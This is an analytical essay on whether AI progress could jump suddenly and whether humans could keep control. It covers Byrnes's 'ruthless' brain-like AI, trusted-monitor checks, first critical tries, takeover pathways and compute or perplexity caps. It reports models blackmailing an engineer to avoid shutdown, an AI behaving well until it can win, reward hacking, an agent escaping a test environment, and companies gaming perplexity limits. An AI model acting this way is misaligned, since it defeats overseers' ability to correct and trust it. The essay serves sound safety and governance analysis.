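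Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor in that sense without raising the overall pace. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research labour to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying that labour. It also seems better to give more weight to the October finding, which came from measurements, than to the later statement, which came from an interview. Still, Google and Anthropic may simply be at different stages.

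### Could AI find the new design?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compared LLMs to ordinary research tools such as search engines. Events in mathematics since then suggest that this comparison understates how much LLMs can contribute to research.

In October 2026, OpenAI published algorithms, found by AI, that multiply large numbers and compute the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The mathematician David Harvey noted that most experts had believed nobody could beat that limit for multiplication. On 24 November, OpenAI showed that the best possible method for the Fourier transform takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps in the standard linear-circuit model. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) describes the result, and a computer has checked the proof.

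The Riemann hypothesis is an even more awkward example for Byrnes, because he used it himself as an example of a hidden discovery. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved it with Claude, guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account suggests that Claude did more than a search engine could.

So AI can find things that experts have missed for decades or thought impossible, which makes it more plausible that AI could find a better way to learn, if one exists. But the Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody can precisely define a "simple core of intelligence", so no program can confirm that someone has found it.

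The Fourier transform is a closer parallel, because OpenAI's AI had to invent a procedure and could score it by counting its steps. Learning algorithms can be scored too. An AI could invent thousands of small networks, train each on the same 100 million words, and keep those that predict text best, all without good taste in research. But a search that kept only the winners of small tests would discard any design that works well only at large scale. It would also discard a brain-like design of the kind Byrnes expects, which would perform worse than LLMs until late in its development.

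A surprising discovery can also have a modest effect. For a million measurements, the new limit is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors that could erase the gain in practice. This improvement is much smaller than the 50,000-fold gain from the 1965 algorithm, and the proof shows that no method of this kind can do much better. AI might also find that today's learning algorithms are already close to a limit.

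OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Until then, AI is probably most likely to find a new design if a person suspects where to look and has AI do most of the searching.

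An AI good enough to find the new design could also speed up the work that follows. Byrnes's upper estimate for that work is 30 person-years, which 1,000 researchers would finish in about a day if AI made each of them ten times faster and the work divided perfectly. The two-week training runs would then take up most of the time, and a project that needed five of them in a row would take ten weeks.

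## Would a sudden jump put the system beyond human control?

AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess within a day, and DeepMind never lost control of it. The program could only choose moves in a game, and people could shut it down. An AI that could do science or run companies would be much harder to contain, but its ability alone wouldn't make it uncontrollable. Concluding that humans would lose control also requires assuming that the AI will have harmful goals unless someone prevents this, that today's safety methods fail on the new design, that developers can't learn from their failures, and that the rest of the world is too weak to respond.

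### Would its goals be harmful?

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be "ruthless", meaning that it would lie, cheat or kill whenever this served its goals, and would treat people only as tools or obstacles. He gives his reasons in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He starts by asking how an AI manages to do anything impressive, since random actions would achieve nothing. He thinks only two answers work in practice. The AI can imitate people who already do impressive things, or it can search for actions that lead to an outcome it favours.

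LLMs mostly imitate people, because training on text makes a model write what a person would write in the same situation. People who sound friendly are usually not plotting against the reader. Later training with rewards mainly selects among habits the model already has. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up odds that a model will prove a hard theorem: 1 in 10^50 before training, 1 in 1,000 after training on text, and 30% after training with rewards. On these figures, training on text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which the odds improve.

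A brain-like AI would start from random connections and learn whatever earns it reward. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but not that it ought to wait its turn. Most people want to fit in because evolution gave them social instincts. The AI would have none unless a programmer wrote them into its reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing. Nobody knows how to write such code, and simple reward functions often have loopholes. One program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Similarly, rewarding an AI for seeming honest also rewards any lie that nobody notices.

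One objection is that human brains also learn from reward, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the problem has a solution. He guesses that the genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are. He therefore uses "ruthless by default" to mean ruthless unless someone solves this technical problem. On this view, a sudden breakthrough is dangerous because it might come before the solution.

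Another objection is that an AI's goals may only need to be roughly right. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values also differ from one another, and that we don't usually consider this a catastrophe. She notes that image generators have learned faces well enough that they almost never leave out the nose, and suggests that AI could similarly learn human values from examples. She adds that an AI with only short-term goals has little reason to take over the world, just as someone trying to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time getting rich.

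Byrnes distinguishes between knowing what people value and wanting it. An AI could understand human values perfectly and use that knowledge to manipulate people. Developers could train a second network to judge behaviour as people would, and use its scores as the reward. But Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find behaviour that scores well but is still bad. An LLM trained too hard on such scores may just repeat the same word, which is harmless. Byrnes fears that with a better learning method, the same flaw would produce an AI that skilfully pursues a strange goal.

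A commenter on the 2026 post suggested that developers might start with an LLM and make it better at pursuing goals, and that its goals might then stay fairly human. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed simulation and have to invent new science, as humanity did. He thinks that which new ideas they keep would have to depend on whether the ideas help achieve goals, and that the influence of human text would gradually fade. The commenter answered that people have done the same thing for thousands of years without losing their social instincts. That seems a good reason to doubt that ruthlessness is inevitable, but it doesn't give developers a way to avoid it.

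Byrnes's argument also applies only to some new designs. He thinks LeCun's plan for AI built on world models has this problem. But looped transformers still learn from human text, so a jump caused by looping would probably produce an AI with much the same habits as today's LLMs. Nobody has tested his prediction on a brain-like AI, because none exists.

### Would today's safety methods work on a new design?

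Developers make LLMs safer partly by rewarding answers that people like and penalizing the model for moving too far from how it behaved after training on text. This gently strengthens good habits the model already has. Byrnes's design would start without such habits, and it couldn't learn much if it were penalized for changing.

It would also keep learning after its developers had tested it. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later, so a test could not show what the AI would be able to do a month later. Even an AI with good intentions might change as it discovered new options.

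Some safety plans use a weaker, trusted AI to check samples of a stronger AI's work. Byrnes doubts this would work with an AI that keeps learning. If the stronger AI has spent six months building up a company, the weaker one can't judge a single decision without knowing most of what led to it, so checking 0.1% of the decisions might take almost as much work as checking them all. This is probably too pessimistic, since auditors sometimes find fraud at companies they know far less about than the managers do.

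No one knows how well alignment training would carry over to a new design, but there is some evidence on how well it carries over to new situations in LLMs, which is an easier question. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though people, not the AI, faced the dilemmas in training. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

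Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* warns that such training makes tests less informative, because the bad behaviour disappears from the test while the underlying problem remains.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and still come to hold different values, depending on which documents they had read. This is a reason for caution about new designs. If the same training can affect two LLMs differently, no one can be sure how it would affect a design that never learned from human text. General lessons might still carry over, such as the value of explaining the reasons for a rule.

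*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current LLMs as "pretty well aligned". The problem can still be unsolved, because a method that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones.

### Do developers get only one try?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of superintelligence can't rely on learning from their failures, as engineers usually do. Developers have to do all their testing on AIs that are too weak to take over, and their methods then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

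Unlike a probe, an AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise correct it. That reason disappears once the AI is confident that it would win against them. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly.

Sotala (2016) explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that getting an AI's values right at the first attempt is much more important if the AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a very short time.

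The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He defines the first critical try as the first time an AI could kill or disempower everyone if it chose to. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AI being too weak to do this, so their safety depends on its goals. They might not know when this point has passed.

Carlsmith accepts that nobody could learn from a failure at that point, but he doesn't think this makes failure likely. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water relies on it not being poisoned, and it almost never is. Developers can also learn from failures that aren't fatal, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power and fails. People sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, because they have practised under similar but less dangerous conditions. Two months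 before Apollo 11 landed, the Apollo 10 crew flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back.

Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that AI developers might not be able to practise on systems similar to the dangerous one. Gradual progress lets them test their methods on a series of AIs, each only slightly more capable than the last. After a sudden jump, the most similar system they had tested might be a toy model or an LLM with a completely different design.

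### Does correction work in practice?

Anthropic's blackmail tests are an example of developers catching a problem early. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and this kind of misbehaviour was one of several problems it found. The dilemmas were fictional, so the company could learn from the failures without harming anyone, and its researchers later found training that reduced such failures. Good test results may still not carry over to real use, and models are harder to oversee when more of their reasoning is hidden.

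Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes roughly this strategy of correcting failures. It compares safety checks to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and argues that developers can catch and fix a badly aligned model even if they don't know how to build a well-aligned one on the first attempt.

The strategy depends on gradual progress. Anthropic had tests that suited LLMs, time to try several kinds of training, and models too weak to stop this work. A sudden jump could remove all these advantages at once, so success with Claude is poor evidence that the same approach would work on a new design that became superhuman in a week.

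A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a single failure is irreversible, because the risk adds up. Developers can tolerate occasional violations only if they can correct the AI after each one.

Developers could choose to slow down after a breakthrough. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead, keep its method secret and use its lead for testing, and he expects the delay to last months at best. He also doubts that the new AI could help make itself safe. He argues that by the time it was good enough at alignment research, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than aligning it. LLMs may be more useful for alignment research than he expects, given their recent achievements in mathematics, but researchers would have to start using them on the problem before the new design appeared.

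### Could the rest of the world stop it?

An AI with bad goals would still have to overcome everyone else. If it could, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings that much power. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can buy drinks from all over the world, because modern people can use what billions of others have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than the smartest person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society.

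Byrnes imagines something much bigger, roughly a million very fast copies of von Neumann who can share thoughts directly. That would be a society in its own right, so Grace's argument doesn't rule it out. But if one copy at human speed needs about one gaming graphics card, as Byrnes estimates, a laboratory with 40 data-centre chips could run perhaps a few hundred. The AI would have to get the rest of its computing power from other people, who would probably have their best chance to stop it before it succeeded.

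Christiano and Byrnes disagree about how easy that would be. Both use the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, such as badly secured computers or chips that are cheap to rent. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could make the world safer by "consuming the 'free energy'" before a rogue AI appears. They might fix the security flaws and put the chips to use, leaving the rogue AI little to exploit.

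In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy depends on how capable the AI is, so a world with no opportunities left for a mediocre AI might still have plenty for a superintelligence. He thinks a superintelligence could outbid or crush mediocre AGIs even if they had been spreading around the world for five years. He also expects that splitting the jump into three steps, or even five, wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before it.

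Whether humans could keep control depends heavily on the size of each step in AI progress. Suppose superintelligence is a million times as capable as today's AI on some scale. If progress came in three equal steps, each AI would be 100 times as capable as the last. With five steps, it would be about 16 times as capable, and with 20 steps, only twice as capable. Defenders who held nearly all the world's chips could probably cope with a rogue AI twice as capable as their own, but perhaps not with one 100 times as capable. Nobody knows how large a gap they could handle. Christiano's argument therefore works well for gradual progress, while Byrnes's depends on the large jump that he already expects for other reasons.

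Using AIs to defend against other AIs creates a new danger, since the defenders might turn against people too. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could be in a position to take over.

| What a takeover would require | How hard is this danger to avoid? |
|---|---|
| One AI tries to take over alone | Avoidable if everyone else stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
| Several AIs agree to act together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to guard against others |
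| Several AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Harder still, because preventing communication between them is not enough |
| Several AIs seek power over a long period, without an agreement | Easier than if they all act at once, because people have time to deal with each AI |

A sudden jump mainly creates the first danger. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in that position, which he considers possible if power stays widely distributed. A gradual takeoff makes this easier but could increase the other dangers, because many powerful AIs would exist at once and people would depend on them.

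### Can a slow takeoff give one group the same advantage?

A single group might also get far ahead without a sudden breakthrough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would transform the world as the industrial revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project could then take over if it chose to.

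He argued from military history that since the industrial revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years has been enough to take over the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough. Leads that long are fairly common. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

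In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained a serious mistake he had later found in this argument. He had assumed that a company with a three-year lead would keep it as progress sped up. But a lead consists of discoveries that rivals don't have, and when everyone works faster, rivals can make the same discoveries in less time.

Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and one company is three years ahead, so it has 300 that nobody else has. Suppose also that a 30-year lead, or 3,000 discoveries, would be enough to take over. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead means having 3,000 extra discoveries. But the company still has only 300, which now put it less than four months ahead, so it needs another 2,700. If it makes 10% of all new discoveries and keeps them secret while everyone else publishes theirs, its lead grows by 100 a year, so reaching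 3,000 would take 27 years.

The result changes if one company does much more of the research. If progress is 100 times faster and the company does 30% of the research, its lead grows by 3,000 a year and it needs only about 11 months. In his review, Kokotajlo suggested that a 30% share of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. These figures overstate the leader's advantage, because real rivals would also keep secrets and might steal some of the leader's.

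Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he was more sceptical that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control through lobbying and political campaigns, and that AIs might already have taken over the company.

A breakthrough in design could give a group the equivalent of the missing 2,700 discoveries all at once. The group's advantage would last only while the idea stayed secret, and a simple idea is easier to steal or rediscover than thousands of small ones. Rivals who learned it could catch up quickly, although Byrnes would say this only gives more people the means to build a dangerous AI.

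## Could a breakthrough be seen coming, or contained?

If a large AI company found a much better design, measurements would probably show it, although outsiders might not see those measurements until months later. A small team working on a cheap design, as in Byrnes's scenario, would give hardly any warning. Most proposals for slowing AI down focus on large training runs or language models, so they would do far more to contain a breakthrough at a large company than one by a small team.

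### What would be visible beforehand?

The earliest sign would probably be a steeper scaling curve in small experiments. A new design can be worse than an LLM at every size anyone has tried and still be on course to overtake it. Suppose that at 10^18 FLOP, the part of its loss above the floor is twice the LLM's, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 28% of that part, compared with 19% for the LLM. The curves then cross at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who trained both designs at a few small sizes could predict this before paying for a large run, as long as the curves stayed straight.

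But somebody has to make the comparison. *Foom & Doom 1* mentions a 2020 paper that plotted such curves for LSTMs and transformers, three years after the transformer came out. Byrnes's design might never appear on such a chart, because its developers could be testing it on games or simulated robots instead of text.

A later sign would be a break in the performance trend of the best models. OpenAI's models had such a break in 2026, but outsiders couldn't measure it until November, when the company published the perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss.

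Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall between February and November would have taken more than five years, so the logarithm was about four and a half years ahead of its old trend by the time OpenAI published its figures. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, however, was only about half a year ahead of its own trend in November, so the lead in perplexity isn't enough to show a breakthrough as large as the transformer. The perplexity figures also don't show whether the cause was a new design, better data or more compute.

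A capability index can't reliably detect small jumps. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that range covers about half a year of progress, so one surprising score is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. In December 2026, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

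Sudden secrecy can be a sign of a breakthrough. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Such a silence would be harder to notice in AI, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. Staffing changes are easier to observe. A company that moves its best researchers to an unnamed project may have found something, but it may also be trying an idea that will fail.

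| Sign | Breakthrough at a large AI company | Byrnes's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper curve in small experiments | Likely, but perhaps secret | Possible, on toy problems few people follow |
| Break in a capability index | Yes, once the company releases or reports a model | Probably not before superintelligence |
| Large orders for chips | Perhaps not, since it already has many | No |
| Unusual hiring | Probably | A few people at most |
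| Researchers stop publishing | Hard to notice | Possibly, if they realize what they have found |

Byrnes doubts that the developers of his design would release it, or even use it much themselves, before it was superintelligent. They wouldn't need revenue to pay for data centres. An engineer who could turn the current version into a product could instead make the next version much better. But Byrnes expects the design to come from people who test toy models and publish their papers and code, so outsiders could see the earlier research. They would struggle to tell which of many thousands of papers mattered.

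Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast gives a possible date but doesn't identify which design to watch for.

### Would a cap on training compute help?

Caps on training runs can contain dangerous AI only if building it takes a lot of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Forethought discusses, would limit each run to 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a fixed cap would gradually stop working. It therefore also proposes a ban on research into better AI algorithms, which it calls "controversial and normally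 a bad idea".

Without such a ban, how long the cap would last depends on how fast efficiency improves under it. The table compares the assumption in the treaty with Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms.

| Improvement in efficiency | Time until a GPT-4-level model fits under the cap | Time until the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run fits |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
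| 30% a year | 11 years | 18 years |

The last column matters because 10^26 FLOP is already enough to train a leading model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often far less. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of them.

Forethought first concludes that a hard cap would work better than people have assumed. If most past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, efficiency would improve more slowly once training runs stopped growing, and the case for banning research would be weaker. But the evidence for this comes mainly from how well models predict text, and it may not apply to reinforcement learning or to small models trained to imitate large ones.

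It also concludes that the opposite policy would work worse than people have assumed. A plan called *AI 2040* would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. But larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Suppose an undiscovered design has the same relation to the transformer as the transformer had to the LSTM. On Forethought's figures, its advantage would grow roughly 100-fold between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP. Researchers might dismiss a twofold gain as tuning, but they would notice a hundredfold one. There would also be enough chips to use the discovery at full scale immediately, which is close to the sudden jump the plan is supposed to prevent.

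Byrnes thinks neither policy would stop the design he fears. He expects training it to take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the treaty's cap, so tens of thousands of groups could do it legally. A cap of 10^22 would prohibit it, but ten H100 chips can do that much computation in about a month, so inspectors would have to know what thousands of small laboratories were running. Byrnes doesn't expect governments to restrict toy models and published papers either. He cites an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and courts found the restriction unconstitutional.

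He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will help researchers who want to replace them. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and describe their own work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust". A compute cap could have a similar effect by giving talented researchers a reason to look for designs that need less compute.

The cap looks much more effective if Greenblatt is right that the first powerful version would need a large cluster. His estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 300 times the treaty's limit. Even if efficiency improved threefold a year, such a system would take about five years to fit under the cap. Governments could use that time, provided they could enforce the cap in every country with enough chips.

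### Would a limit on perplexity work better?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they didn't say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

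They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, as Pachocki had eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large amount of data. If so, measuring how well the network predicts tells you a lot about everything built on it.

A limit based on perplexity would catch efficient models that a compute cap could miss. A design that predicted text as well as today's best models with a hundredth of the compute could stay under a compute cap, but its low perplexity would reveal its ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

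Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks. The most important is that perplexity doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, which comes after they have learned to predict text. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, a gap of more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

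Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a company could halve the probability of every real token and assign the other half to a meaningless one. That would add 0.69 to the logarithm of perplexity, equivalent to more than four years of progress even at OpenAI's 2026 pace. The company could undo the change at any time by ignoring the meaningless token. A limit would therefore need auditors who can read the training code, since they would probably catch this.

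Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

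Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then after two years a company that broke the limit, or anyone who stole the methods, could immediately use a ninefold gain. They therefore want to restrict research on such algorithms as well, which raises the treaty's hardest problem again.

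None of this is much use for a system that isn't a language model. Perplexity requires a probability for every possible next token, and a robot controller or a world model may not produce any. Testers could ask the system to guess the next token, but the result would be misleading, because people are worse at this than even fairly small LLMs. An AI that learned as people do could be able to run a company and still have a worse perplexity than a chatbot from 2022.

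Kaplan's additional measures would apply to any design, since they depend on what a system can do. They would still come too late if one training run took the system from unimpressive to superintelligent. To catch this in time, its developers would have to pause the run at intervals and test the system. In a two-week run, daily tests would give them at most 14 chances to notice the change, and they would need a reason to test an apparently useless system so carefully.

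### How long would one developer keep the lead?

The lag between models with downloadable weights and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, so a government can no longer contain the design by dealing with a handful of companies.

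These gaps start when a closed model is released, so they leave out the time since its developer discovered how to build it. Anthropic had kept its August model internal for about four months when it published the results. Adding that to the three-to-seven-month gap gives a total lead of 7 to 11 months. For reasoning models, the total was around 14 months. OpenAI had a prototype at least ten months before it released o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, about four months after o1.

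A secret design could stay exclusive for much longer. When a company releases a model, rivals learn that the method works, can study how the model behaves, and may be able to train their own models on its answers. They would get none of this help if the developer released nothing. The figures also come from companies that mostly knew which general design to use. A rival without the key idea might spend years on the wrong one.

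However, researchers change jobs, and they can explain a simple idea in one conversation. If the design also needed very few chips, a rival that learned the idea could reproduce the design within weeks.

A lead of about a year would matter most in a fast takeoff. If superintelligence followed the breakthrough within weeks, the first developer could have it long before anyone else had the new design. If takeoff lasted five years, rivals would have the same design for most of that time, though the leader could have used its early advantage to pull further ahead.

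### What should people prepare now?

Byrnes wants alignment methods and procedures for testing AI in isolation to be ready before the new design looks important, because he thinks there may be no time to invent them afterward. This means working on a system that doesn't exist yet, but he argues that researchers can already study the brain, as he does.

Very few people are doing this work, and it could turn out useless if the new design isn't much like a brain. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Greenblatt, who disagrees with much of Byrnes's scenario, gives only a 65% chance that LLMs are the key route to AGI if it arrives before 2035. Someone who shares Greenblatt's odds should probably want more than 5% of the effort to go to other designs, although some work on LLMs would help with those too.

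People who expect a gradual takeoff have more reason to want institutions that can respond over several years. These could include auditors with access to companies' training code, rules for reporting unreleased models, and agreements on when to slow down. Altman and Brockman argue that companies have to adopt such rules together, because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

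Byrnes sees a dilemma in relying on these institutions in his scenario. If the developers tell the world how their design works, others will copy it and takeoff will become even faster. If they keep it secret, outside experts can't evaluate it or help make it safe. Giving a few trusted auditors confidential access could reduce the problem, but someone would have to choose them and agree on the terms before the discovery.

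The two sides' plans partly overlap. Byrnes would like governments to state publicly that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. That would also make limits easier to negotiate. Better procedures for testing a dangerous system in isolation would help with any design, including an LLM.

Byrnes's advice hardly depends on when the new design arrives. It may be 25 years away, but he points out that people already plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement. Institutions take years to build, so even a government that expects a slow takeoff can't safely wait for a break in the trend before it starts preparing.
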